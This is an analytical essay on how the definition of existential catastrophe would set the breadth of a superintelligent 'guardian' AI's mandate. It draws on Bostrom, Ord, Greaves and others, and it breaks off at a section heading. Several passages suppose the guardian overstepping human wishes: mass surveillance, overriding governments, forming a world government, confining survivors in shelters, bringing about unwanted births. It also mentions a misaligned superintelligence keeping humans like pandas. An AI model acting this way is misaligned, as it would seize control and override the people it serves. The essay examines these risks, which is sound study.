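# How the definition of existential catastrophe sets the breadth of an AI's mandate to prevent it

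## What a threat-blocking mandate is and the three definitions it might use

A threat-blocking mandate is an instruction to a superintelligent AI, here called the guardian, to prevent existential catastrophes and otherwise leave the world alone. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that ends humanity's future or ruins it for good, but philosophers who study such events disagree about exactly which ones count. No one has built a guardian, though there are related proposals, including the "AI Nanny" of AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The mandate is appealing because it seems modest. People go on running their own affairs, and the guardian intervenes only when humanity's whole future is at stake. How much it would intervene in practice depends heavily on how existential catastrophe is defined.

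Suppose a guardian sees a world dictatorship forming. The takeover will kill few people, and the regime will feed its subjects and keep the hospitals open. It will also watch everyone so closely that no revolt can succeed, and the guardian expects it to last as long as humanity does. If the mandate covers only human extinction, the guardian must not intervene, because it has been told to leave everything else alone. It must intervene if the mandate covers the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, and probably before the regime has finished forming.

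*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) describes a close variant of this case. A totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and rules by mass surveillance for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up enough ash to stop agriculture for decades and nobody survives. If only the end of our descendants counts as an existential catastrophe, the catastrophe is the eruption. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think this picks the wrong event, since the worst of the damage came when the regime took hold. A guardian with a mandate against extinction alone would ignore the regime for millennia and then stop the eruption, which would keep the dictatorship going.

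"Existential catastrophe" can be read in three ways. The extinction reading covers only the premature end of humanity and its successors. The collapse reading also covers a loss of civilisation that is never reversed. The potential reading covers any permanent and drastic reduction in humanity's potential, whether or not it involves extinction or collapse. "Potential" here means, roughly, the good future that humanity could still bring about.

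Each broader definition includes the narrower ones, so widening the definition only adds events. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) draws similar lines based on what has become fixed, distinguishing a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and a world whose civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form. For AI in particular, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate extinction and irreversible collapse from permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses all meaningful influence over its long-term course, perhaps while living in prosperity. They add that avoiding one of these endpoints does not establish that humanity has avoided the others. Collapse or disempowerment could still occur under a guardian that had made extinction impossible.

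In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves gives the usual reason for defining existential catastrophe more broadly than extinction, which is that a definition in terms of extinction omits outcomes that analysts fear about as much. These include a war or pandemic that leaves a small population at subsistence forever, a permanent totalitarian regime, and a climate so altered that the Earth can permanently support far fewer people. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives a starker example, in which a misaligned superintelligence takes over and preserves *Homo sapiens* much as humans preserve giant pandas. Greaves also points out that the disappearance of our species need not be a catastrophe if the beings that replace us are as intelligent and sentient as we are.

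The term "existential risk" is often used loosely, which is mostly harmless because readers can allow for it. The review article *Extinction of the human species* (2025), for example, notes that existential risk includes irrecoverable collapse and some dystopias, but then uses the term for scenarios related to extinction. In an instruction to a superintelligence, the same looseness would determine whether the AI opposes a dictatorship that humanity survives.

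### The guardian as a singleton

Under any of the definitions, the guardian needs enough power that nobody can stop it from doing its job. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this arrangement a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (2006) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

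The concept of a singleton is broader than that of a world government. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine could each be a singleton. Bostrom also allows for a moral code that everyone adopts and enforces, if it coordinates behaviour across world society. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

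Bostrom also remarks that a superintelligent singleton might make itself "virtually undetectable" in its inhabitants' daily dealings by enforcing only a few background conditions, such as security. This picture makes a threat-blocking mandate attractive. It is also coherent, because the definition of a singleton covers only what the agency can do, not how much of it the agency does. A guardian could have the power to tax the world and never use it. Whether anyone would notice the guardian depends on the conditions it has to enforce. Stopping anyone from releasing a virus that kills everyone might rarely affect ordinary life, but stopping any regime from becoming permanent would involve the guardian in politics.

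In Bostrom's account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races that no single state can leave safely. The drawback is that everything then depends on a single decision-maker. A badly run state loses ground to its rivals, its people emigrate, ideas arrive from abroad, and better societies serve as a model for reformers. A bad singleton has none of these correctives, and Bostrom thinks that surveillance and other security technologies could make one permanently stable. An error in the guardian's mandate could therefore be very hard to correct.

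In the opening case, if the guardian could overrule the dictatorship, the dictatorship is not the highest agency and so is not a singleton. It would be permanent partly because the guardian had no instruction to remove it.

### Bostrom's two definitions and two classifications

The potential reading comes from Bostrom's work. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which introduced the concept, defines an existential risk as one that, if it came about, would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines it as any risk that threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or "the permanent and ...".

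The added word "premature" excludes the case where humanity realises a reasonably large part of its potential and then dies out with the last usable energy in the universe, which Bostrom counts as a success. The word "desirable" makes explicit a value judgement that the earlier wording left implicit. Both versions refer to Earth-originating intelligent life, so descendants who have altered themselves until they are no longer biologically recognisable as human still count as humanity. Bostrom also suggests that permanently preventing such a transformation might itself be an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki, by contrast, define extinction as the disappearance of every living member of *Homo sapiens*. A guardian whose mandate used that definition would have grounds to block the transformation that Bostrom wants to keep possible.

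Under the potential reading, a loss must be permanent as well as drastic to count as an existential catastrophe. The 2002 paper classes a Nazi-style Reich that lasts for a decade as an "endurable" risk, since humanity could recover, though Bostrom adds that endurable does not mean acceptable. This reading has an uncomfortable implication for a guardian, which may have to bring down a fairly comfortable tyranny that would last forever but leave alone a murderous one that will fall in ten years.

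Bostrom sorted existential risks twice. The classes of 2002 turn on "posthumanity", his word for a much more capable successor to the present human condition:

- Bangs: intelligent life from Earth dies out in a relatively sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate.
- Crunches: human life goes on, but humanity can never develop into posthumanity.
- Shrieks: humanity attains some form of posthumanity, but only a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable.
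- Whimpers: a posthuman civilisation arises and then evolves, gradually and irrevocably, until the things we value have all but vanished.

The classes of 2013 turn on technological maturity, meaning capabilities that give a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum:

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because civilisation collapses without recovering, because progress levels off, or because collapse and recovery alternate.
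- Flawed realization: humanity reaches maturity in a way that achieves only a small part of the possible value and that nobody can put right. The flaw may be there throughout, or a good start may be bound to decay.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later developments destroy them.

| Reading | Classes of 2002 | Classes of 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Bangs; whimpers only where they end in extinction | Human extinction; flawed realization and subsequent ruination only where they end in extinction |
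| Collapse | As above, plus crunches in which civilisation falls and never recovers | As above, plus unrecovered collapse, before or after maturity |
| Potential | All four | All four |

Some scenarios are hard to classify. Alternating collapse and recovery does not fit the collapse reading well, because civilisation recovers from every collapse except the last. In the 2002 paper, a world government is a crunch if a static regime holds humanity below the posthuman level for good, and a shriek if an intolerant regime governs a posthuman world and realises little of what that world could contain. The 2013 scheme makes the same distinction, between stagnation and flawed realization. The dictatorship in the opening case could be either, depending on what it does with technology, and only the potential reading covers it.

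Bostrom also notes that extinction and permanent stagnation are defined by purely descriptive criteria, whereas flawed realization and subsequent ruination require a value judgement. So a guardian using the extinction or collapse definition must answer factual questions, some of them very hard. If it uses the potential definition, it must also judge which futures are good.

### Four questions about breadth

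A mandate can be broad or narrow in four ways. The first is which events count, and the definition settles that directly. The other three also depend on the definition, but they can vary even when it stays the same.

A guardian's watch scope, meaning what it must observe, depends on where a catastrophe could begin. Even a short list of forbidden events can require a great deal of watching. Bostrom's 2013 paper considers the discovery of an easily made technology that causes extremely widespread harm and cannot feasibly be defended against. To keep such a technology out of use, a guardian might have to watch anyone able to make it. Other facts are hard to observe because someone conceals them. Greaves describes a case called Secret lock-in, where lock-in means that a state of affairs has become practically impossible to change. A resistance movement hopes to overthrow a world dictatorship,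 and only the regime's inner core knows that its AI has made the regime permanent. A guardian on the potential reading would need to know that the regime had become permanent.

A guardian must also decide how early to act. Bostrom argues that a reactive approach fails against existential risks, because there is no chance to learn from the first failure. But acting early means acting against precursors, which are activities that are harmless in themselves but are steps towards a catastrophe. It also means acting on probabilities. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but Bostrom counts it as an existential risk at the time, given what people then knew. A guardian with better physics would have let the test proceed, but one with the knowledge of 1945 would have had to decide the highest chance of ending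 the world it could tolerate. Neither Bostrom's definitions nor the mandate itself sets that threshold.

The last question is the guardian's action scope, meaning the powers it needs. Bostrom observes that any state with a space industry could build a defence against asteroids, while other dangers might require control over every significant group or individual. He also warns that coordination strong enough to monitor the whole world population would create existential risks of its own unless it had adequate safeguards.

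Powers used to prevent an existential catastrophe can do lasting harm without causing such a catastrophe themselves. In a case from *Beyond Existential Risk*, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but would make future civilisation 5% less valuable at all times. If a surviving civilisation has a value of 1 and an extinct one has a value of 0, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it. A permanent loss of 5% is not drastic, so it is not an existential catastrophe under any of the three definitions. A guardian that minimised the probability of catastrophe, a policy close to the rule that Bostrom calls maxipok, would therefore form the government even though this lowers expected value. The instruction to leave everything else alone weighs against forming it, but the mandate does not specify which instruction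 takes priority when the two conflict.

### Six test cases

The differences between the readings show most clearly when the same events come before each of them:

- An engineered pathogen: a small group is designing a virus that could kill everyone.
- A nuclear war with survivors: the great powers use their arsenals, industrial civilisation falls, and scattered populations live on.
- A large asteroid: a body ten kilometres across is on course to hit the Earth.
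- A permanent world dictatorship: the regime of the opening case, which kills few people and never ends.
- Vast hidden computations that suffer: someone secretly runs enormous numbers of digital minds in misery while the rest of the world flourishes.
- Slow displacement of human values by competition: those who give up what people care about outcompete those who keep it, and nobody chooses the result.

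Bostrom lists engineered pathogens, nuclear war and asteroid impacts among the bangs, though he concedes that people might survive a nuclear war and civilisation might never return. His leading example of a whimper is the displacement of values, or value erosion. The suffering computations have no obvious place in either classification. They are an example of a suffering risk, or s-risk, which is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond any that has existed on Earth. In a note to the 2013 paper, Bostrom mentions that his scale of severity could extend to a "hellish" level, for conditions much worse than death, but he does not explore the possibility.

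## Extinction only: the narrowest definition and how much it still requires

A guardian that prevents only extinction seems to have the easiest task of the three, because extinction is unmistakable and whether it has happened is a matter of fact. The definition is still harder to write than it looks. Greaves reaches a usable version only after rejecting simpler ones, and each change alters what the guardian may let happen.

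### From "the human species" to "Earth-originating life"

The simplest definition of existential catastrophe is human extinction. Greaves finds two faults in this definition. It omits Bostrom's word "premature", so it counts even an extinction that no one could prevent. It also counts our replacement by successors as a catastrophe, even if they share what Greaves thinks makes humans special, a high capacity for well-being and the intelligence to develop technology.

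A definition based on the extinction of "intelligent and sentient life on Earth" would allow for successors, but it would also class it as a catastrophe if people left a ruined Earth and flourished on other planets. Without "on Earth", our own extinction would not count if some unrelated alien civilisation survived. Greaves therefore specifies where the life originated and settles on "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

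Under this definition, the guardian may let machines replace every human being, provided the machines are intelligent and can feel. The definition places no conditions on how the replacement happens, so the guardian could allow such machines to massacre humanity as well as to succeed it peacefully over thousands of years.

Greaves's wording refers to sentient life, while Bostrom's requires only intelligence, which he takes to mean the capacity to develop language, science, technology and cumulative culture. Machines with no inner life might have that capacity. If they replaced us, a guardian using Greaves's wording would count it as extinction, but one using Bostrom's would not. (Bostrom does regard such a world as a catastrophe, but as a flawed realization, which only the potential reading covers.) Greaves adds that an AI that feels nothing might wipe out humanity and then create large numbers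 of other beings with good lives, which need not be a catastrophe either. A guardian that applied her wording literally would still have to stop it, because sentient life from Earth would have ended, at least for a time.

"Premature" needs interpretation too. In his 2013 classification, Bostrom takes it to mean "before technological maturity", but he also imagines humanity deciding, after long collective deliberation, that a quick end is better than going on. He thinks this is unlikely, but that the means to do it might be worth having if we first became wise enough not to use them by mistake. In the 2002 paper, he treats mistaken collective suicide as an existential risk, though an extremely improbable one. If everyone freely stopped having children, the guardian would have to decide whether they were making a mistake. If it thought they were, its mandate would give it a reason to bring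 about births that nobody wants.

### The last survivors

Bostrom quotes a passage in which the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war destroys all of future history. He believed that most people hold the opposite view. Bostrom estimates roughly that if a billion people could live on the Earth at any one time for another billion years, at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length are still to come.

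Parfit still held that the war with survivors is worse than peace. With about eight billion people alive, that war would kill more than 7.9 billion and leave some 80 million. A guardian on the extinction reading would have no reason to prevent it unless it made the survivors' extinction more likely. The collapse reading covers whether the survivors could rebuild.

Not everyone accepts Parfit's ranking. Greaves points out that extinction is naturally seen as enormously bad under totalism, the view that the value of a world is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives. The implications are less clear on a person-affecting view, which holds roughly that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. On such a view, the step from 99% to 100% may add little harm beyond the deaths of the last 1%. A mandate that leaves out the first 99% would then prioritize the smaller harm over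 the much larger one.

In Cotton-Barratt and Ord's case of the regime and the supervolcano, the guardian may ignore the regime unless it leaves people exposed to dangers that the guardian cannot be sure of stopping. They remark that once the regime was locked in, it was only a matter of time before something ended humanity. If the regime does leave people exposed in this way, it is itself a step towards extinction, so the guardian has a reason to remove it. By the same reasoning, the guardian would have a reason to protect an equally brutal regime that was good at keeping people alive.

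The guardian could also comply with little effort by persuading a few thousand volunteers to live in a sealed, self-sufficient shelter with everything they need to raise children there. This would be sensible as one precaution among many. But once the shelter is secure, a virus that kills everybody outside it no longer causes extinction, so a guardian instructed to leave everything else alone would have to let the virus spread. If the guardian is also trying to make extinction as unlikely as possible, it has a reason to keep the inhabitants inside forever, since contact with the outside could bring infection in. The misaligned superintelligence that keeps humans as humans keep pandas would also be a success by this standard. The mandate could require the survivors to be numerous, free or prosperous, but each such requirement would move it towards one of the broader readings.

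### Pathogens, nanotechnology and the watch scope

A shelter might be useless against a technology that consumed the whole biosphere, and the guardian might not trust the shelter to keep out every disease. So the guardian has to look for threats at their source, where the narrow definition saves it much less work than one might expect.

Bostrom describes the worst version of an engineered pathogen as a virus that combines long latency with high virulence and mortality. Long latency means the virus could infect much of the world before anyone fell ill, so a guardian that waited for the first patients might be too late. It has to intervene while the virus is still being developed.

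The people running the project may not know that it is dangerous. Bostrom gives the example of Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice. They accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus does not affect humans, but Bostrom reports a suspicion that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier, and the work soon appeared in the open literature. A guardian that watched only for terrorists would have missed this work, because the researchers meant no harm, and would have needed to follow research on pest control to find it.

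Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a technology that lets five semi-skilled people, working for a year, make a biological agent whose release at a single point kills billions. He thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years after such a discovery unless policing and international cooperation became far stronger than they are now. But billions of deaths are not extinction, so on the extinction reading the guardian must distinguish this agent from one that would kill everyone, and must leave the lesser one alone. This is hard to judge because, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, human populations are widely dispersed and live in different circumstances, so an argument that something would kill everyone has to explain why nobody would adapt or escape. The teams making the two agents would also use much the same equipment and methods, so the guardian could tell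 them apart only by inspecting both. Under a narrower definition, the guardian therefore stops fewer projects but still has to inspect about as many.

Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the small fraction of people who would choose mass destruction whatever the penalty, out of hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it, which today would mean more than 8,000 people. The Effective Altruism Forum post *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause global catastrophes. This objection has some force where destroying civilisation would take hundreds of separate attacks, but much less against a pathogen that a single group can make and release. Bostrom estimates that even halving the residual might cut the risk from easily used weapons by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows, even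 to within several orders of magnitude, how many attackers it would take to destroy civilisation.

The point about precursors is clearer with nanotechnology. In his 2002 paper Bostrom supposes that a leading laboratory has just built an assembler, a device that can make many kinds of objects with atomic precision. Assemblers would be enormously useful, and building one harms nobody. But someone could also use one to make bacteria-sized robots that copy themselves and feed on the biosphere, and in this scenario the plans for them may already be on the internet. Building a defence is much harder than building the robots. Most of the research behind the assembler is public, so other laboratories will soon have their own. Bostrom concludes that sooner or later somebody would release a destructive robot, and that the only option is to stop assemblers from spreading until a defence is in place.

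Bostrom proposes that states agree to temporary limits on the uses of assemblers, backed by thorough monitoring, rather than a complete ban. Participating states would put pressure on any state that refused to join, and use force if persuasion failed. He would even treat a decision to develop the technology without adequate regulation as an act of aggression. A guardian with the same aim would need the power to inspect workshops in every country and to override governments that had attacked nobody. Inspectors can find the rare materials and large plants that nuclear weapons require, but assemblers might need neither, and with robots that replicate in the wild "even a single breach could be terminal".

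A superintelligent guardian might avoid some of this by building the defence itself. Bostrom expects superintelligence to speed up progress in nanotechnology and so shorten the dangerous period. The guardian would have less to inspect if it had a universal antiviral treatment, or machines in the environment that destroyed the replicators. This would narrow its watch scope but widen its action scope, because it would need permission to distribute the treatment or release the machines worldwide. The defence might also fail, as vaccination did for half of those mice.

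### One dangerous project among ten million

Bostrom sketches one possible form of very intensive monitoring, in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software classifies what the wearer is doing, and human officers review anything suspicious. He estimates that covering the world's population would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of global economic output in total. Apart from its effects on political freedom, such a system would make mistakes, and when the target is very rare, nearly all its alarms would be false.

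Suppose that ten million projects worldwide use techniques that could lead to an extinction-level pathogen, and that exactly one of them will. The guardian's test always flags the dangerous project. It also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones by mistake:

9,999,999 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

So the guardian flags about 10,001 projects, of which one is dangerous. Any given flagged project has about a 0.01% chance of being that one. If the guardian shut down every project it flagged, it would close about 10,000 harmless projects to stop the dangerous one.

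An error rate of 0.1% is good for existing technology. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, puts the false-alarm rates of most machine-learning systems for detecting network intruders at around 1%, with 0.1% a rare exception. At 1%, the guardian would face 100,000 false alarms. Gathering more data about each person does not necessarily reduce that number. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) argues that as a system monitors more attributes, more innocent people match several suspicious criteria by chance.

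A superintelligence could presumably do much better, and it would not have to act on the first alarm. It could test the 10,001 flagged projects again. If the second test had the same error rate, and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, about ten innocent projects would remain flagged alongside the guilty one. A third test would probably clear those ten. But each round means investigating innocent people more closely and adds another chance of missing the dangerous project. If every test missed 1% of dangerous projects, three in a row would miss about 3% in total.

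Even a highly intelligent guardian may be unable to tell early on which projects are dangerous. A team making a vaccine and a team making a weapon may at first order the same materials and run the same experiments, and a third team may not yet know what it will find. Unless the guardian can read the teams' intentions, it has no evidence yet to tell them apart, and the mousepox researchers show that intentions can be a poor guide. If the guardian waits, it will have better evidence and raise fewer false alarms, but it will have less time to act.

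The harm from a false alarm depends on what follows it. A covert second check might only invade people's privacy, whereas a raid could end their careers. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) warns that systems for screening travellers flag many innocent people, who risk violations of their rights to privacy, data protection, non-discrimination and an effective remedy in court. It also found that public acceptance of such errors was surprisingly high. People might tolerate much mistaken scrutiny from an AI guardian too, although screening passengers is much less intrusive than inspecting the world's laboratories.

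### As low as possible, or below a stated level

The guardian also needs a rule for deciding when it has done enough. Bostrom proposes that people who want to benefit humanity as a whole follow maxipok, the rule of maximising the probability of an "OK outcome". An OK outcome is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe, which on the extinction reading means any future in which Earth-originating life does not go extinct prematurely.

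In 2002 Bostrom called maxipok "a kind of satisficing rule", meaning it accepts what is good enough. It does treat a splendid future and a barely acceptable one as equal, but however small the risk of extinction, it favours any action that reduces that risk further, without weighing the action's drawbacks. Bostrom offers maxipok only as a rule of thumb and accepts that there are other moral ends. Other commitments, limited power and the need for sleep also restrain a person who follows it, but an AI guardian might have none of these restraints.

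The alternative is a risk ceiling, an instruction to keep the probability of catastrophe below a stated level. Write p(a) for the probability of extinction if the guardian adopts policy a, and c for the ceiling. The two rules are then:

- Maxipok: choose the policy with the lowest p(a).
- Risk ceiling: choose any policy for which p(a) is no higher than c.

Suppose the chance of extinction this century is 1%. Inspecting the most dangerous laboratories would cut it to 0.1%, inspecting every laboratory to 0.01%, and recording every conversation on Earth to 0.009%. With a ceiling of 0.1%, the guardian could stop after the first measure. Under maxipok, it would record the conversations. The instruction to leave everything else alone affects the guardian's choice only when several policies meet the ceiling, as they often will. It can then lead the guardian to choose the least intrusive of them.

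Bostrom uses something like a ceiling in the nanotechnology case. He wants the intervention to reduce the threat "to an acceptable level" and to be no greater than that aim requires. He also suggests compensating the people of the offending country. This policy is more restrained than maxipok, which appears in the same paper.

A ceiling on extinction risk also has problems, and the first is the period it covers. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year, which Bostrom converts to 9.5% over a century. Over a thousand years the same rate gives about 63%. If a guardian held the risk at a ceiling of 0.1% a year, extinction would therefore probably occur within a millennium. To keep the total risk small over a very long future, the annual ceiling must fall towards zero, and the guardian would demand more as it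 fell. The guardian may also be unable to get the risk below the ceiling, and the mandate would have to specify what it should do then.

A ceiling narrows the action scope more than the watch scope. To know that the risk is below 0.1%, the guardian must know what the laboratories are doing, including those it will leave alone. And if it were told to be as certain as possible that the risk was below the ceiling, its task would again be endless, because there is always something more to check.

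### When the estimate is wrong

Both rules depend on the guardian's estimate of the risk, and estimates of very small risks are unreliable in a particular way. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. What the report provides is the probability of the catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then:

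P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose that figure is one in a billion and the argument looks very solid, with a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw. Suppose also that if the argument is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk and accounts for almost all of it, so P(X), the overall probability of the catastrophe, is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

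A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny given to the best ones. Arguments can fail in their background theory, in the model that applies the theory, or in the calculations. When the United States tested the Castle Bravo bomb in 1954, its designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Particle physicists ran an accelerator at Brookhaven for five years on a safety argument with a significant gap. The argument relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but observers would find that their own planet had survived even if most planets had not.

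Ord and colleagues then work out what a ceiling would require for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, supposing that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive, so the probability of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the chance of a flaw in the safety argument is one in ten thousand, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%, and they see no good reason to assume it is that low. They count only people alive at the time. With the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's estimate, the same limit would require a probability below one in ten trillion.

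These numbers are worse for a guardian that has to clear ten million projects. If each carried a remaining risk of one in a million, the expected number of catastrophes would be ten. Ordinary laboratory work is clearly much safer than that, since we have done a great deal of it without causing extinction, but new techniques have no such record. To keep the total risk below 0.1%, the average risk per project must be below one in ten billion. If a flawed all-clear meant a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, the guardian could be wrong in no more than one all-clear in ten million. It could strengthen its case with several independent arguments for the safety of each project, as physicists did for the collider, but it could never fully account for errors in its own reasoning.

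One objection to all this is that it would prohibit almost any action. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which defends taking even improbable disasters seriously when the stakes are high enough, replies that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are very far from tiny. That may be right about AI, but a guardian would have to deal with tiny probabilities every day. Ord and colleagues answer more generally that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, so the world seems just as likely to end if you hold on to it, and the two possibilities cancel out.

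The risks of a virology laboratory do not cancel out as neatly, because its work could end in disaster in a known way. But a guardian that shut down all 10,000 innocent projects in the earlier example could also make extinction more likely, since some of them might have produced the vaccine or detector that stopped a later pathogen. Even under maxipok, then, the guardian would have to leave some suspicious work alone, but only where the work improved humanity's chances of survival, and it would give no weight to the researchers' own interest in continuing.

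## Irrecoverable collapse: judging in advance what humanity could not rebuild

An AI guardian that interprets existential catastrophe as irrecoverable collapse has to establish both that civilisation has collapsed, or is about to, and that people will never rebuild it. It can confirm a collapse by observation, but whether anyone will rebuild depends on the whole of the future.

### Collapse and permanence

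Roman, in *Theories and Models*, reports Joseph Tainter's definition of collapse as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. This fits the fall of a single empire as well as a worldwide disaster. Luisa Rodriguez, who has studied whether the fall of civilisation would lead to extinction, uses a definition that a guardian could check more easily. Nearly all of the world's critical systems (industrial farming, water supply, power, transport, telecommunications and effective government) must produce little or nothing, at the same time, for more than six months. Neither definition requires the loss to be permanent, so if engineers restored everything in the seventh month, the event would still count as a collapse but not as an existential catastrophe.

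Whether a collapse is permanent also depends on what counts as recovery. Bostrom's 2002 paper describes a crunch in which a primitive society survives but never regains current technological levels. By that standard, a world that regained windmills and sailing ships but advanced no further would not have recovered. If the mandate required only cities, writing and organised states, the same world would count as recovered, and preventing the collapse would fall outside the AI's mandate.

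Bostrom's 2013 paper describes three forms of permanent stagnation. The collapse reading clearly covers unrecovered collapse. It does not cover plateauing, because civilisation does not collapse when progress levels off, even if the guardian halts that progress. Recurrent collapse, in which civilisation keeps collapsing and recovering, is harder to classify.

Bostrom thinks recurrent collapse would need an unusual cause, strong enough to destroy global civilisation but too weak to cause extinction. It would also have to strike again each time civilisation reached a certain level, whatever people had learned from earlier failures. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* describes a possible example. Suppose that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In the worse version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons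 until society has fallen so far that it can no longer build the bombs. Survivors hand down the secret, or later physicists rediscover it, and the danger returns as soon as people can again make sheet glass and electric generators.

Even so, such a cycle is unlikely to last long. If each rebuilt civilisation had a 90% chance of collapsing and recovering, the cycle would have about a 12% chance of lasting 20 rounds. Eventually civilisation would either progress towards maturity or collapse for good. Only a permanent collapse counts as an existential catastrophe, so the guardian would have to let every earlier one happen and recognise the permanent one when it came.

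### What could stop people from rebuilding

Bostrom thinks one might expect people to rebuild eventually even after a global thermonuclear war, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain why recovery would fail. His explanation, in a 2002 paper, is that we may have used up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals, which a primitive society would need to rebuild. Existential Crunch's *How long until recovery after collapse?*, part of a running review of research on societal collapse, points out that many metals may be easier to get next time, because we have already refined them and people would only have to melt them down, though this does not apply to the coal we have burnt.

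Loss of knowledge could also hold people back. Rodriguez recalls the Franklin expedition, whose hundred or so members died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. Most people alive today would be just as helpless without shops and running water. But one to two billion people are probably subsistence farmers, who already know how to grow food. She also expects leftover supplies to keep some survivors alive for one to ten years, long enough to learn to feed themselves. The risk to advanced knowledge comes later, after everyone who ran the old systems has died, though people could still study books and abandoned engines.

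Having too few people is an obstacle only after enormous losses. Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population, the smallest that has enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth, at somewhere between 100 and 1,000. Suppose that 8 million people survive in 800 separate groups of 10,000, and that each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is

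0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same 99%, the figure rises to 45%, but she finds it hard to believe that groups so large would fail so often. The independence assumption matters a great deal. A drought might finish off the groups in one region, whereas a change in the global climate could harm all of them at once. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not only when somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000 people are left.

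The climate may be the most serious obstacle. Farming arose independently in several regions at around the same time, after the last glacial period ended about 11,700 years ago, which suggests that it needed a stable and temperate climate. In a companion draft on stagnation, Rodriguez infers from this that people would soon farm again wherever the climate allowed. But extreme global warming could make the climate unsuitable for hundreds of thousands of years. Rodriguez wrote the draft in 2019 and 2020, and when she published it more than two years later, she said this risk was probably her biggest reason for now thinking permanent stagnation somewhat more likely.

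### How good the forecasts are

Farming arose independently many times, but the industrial revolution happened only once. Historians disagree about whether the Roman Empire and Song China came close to industrialising or lacked some rare ingredient. Rodriguez allows for both possibilities. Her best guess is that the right conditions arise about once in 10,000 years. On a pessimistic assumption, under which only one in ten reruns of history would have industrialised as early as ours did, the expected wait is 90,000 years. Survivors would start with scrap, tools and books, which she estimates would make recovery about 3 to 90 times faster than the original process. Recovery would then take between 100 and 3,700 years on her best guess, and between 1,000 and 33,000 on the pessimistic assumption.

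She then asks whether humanity would last that long. The genus *Homo* has survived natural dangers for long enough to suggest a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 870,000. The chance of surviving T years is then

(1 − 1/870,000)ᵀ

which is 99.99% for 100 years and about 96% for 33,000. Rodriguez puts the odds of recovering technological civilisation at between 97% and 99.99%.

These odds look more reassuring than they should, because the calculation assumes that people who survive long enough will industrialise and counts only natural extinction as a way to fail. If the lack of coal made an industrial revolution impossible, the survivors could live for a million years without having one, and the calculated odds would be the same. Rodriguez herself warns that parts of the draft are likely to be substantially wrong.

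*How long until recovery after collapse?* reaches a similar timescale by a different method. It estimates about 2,000 years from hunting and gathering to settled farming, 2,500 from there to a complex pre-industrial state, and 500 more to modern industry. The 2,500-year figure comes from a study of 23 historical sequences around the world, in which societies typically took about that long to grow from low to high complexity. The total is around 5,000 years if conditions are favourable, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. Existential Crunch rates a return to pre-industrial levels as likely if the collapse has not ruined the environment, and anything beyond that as quite uncertain. An AI charged with preventing existential catastrophe could therefore expect humanity to recover from most collapses if recovery meant organised states, but not if it meant industry.

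### The nuclear war case

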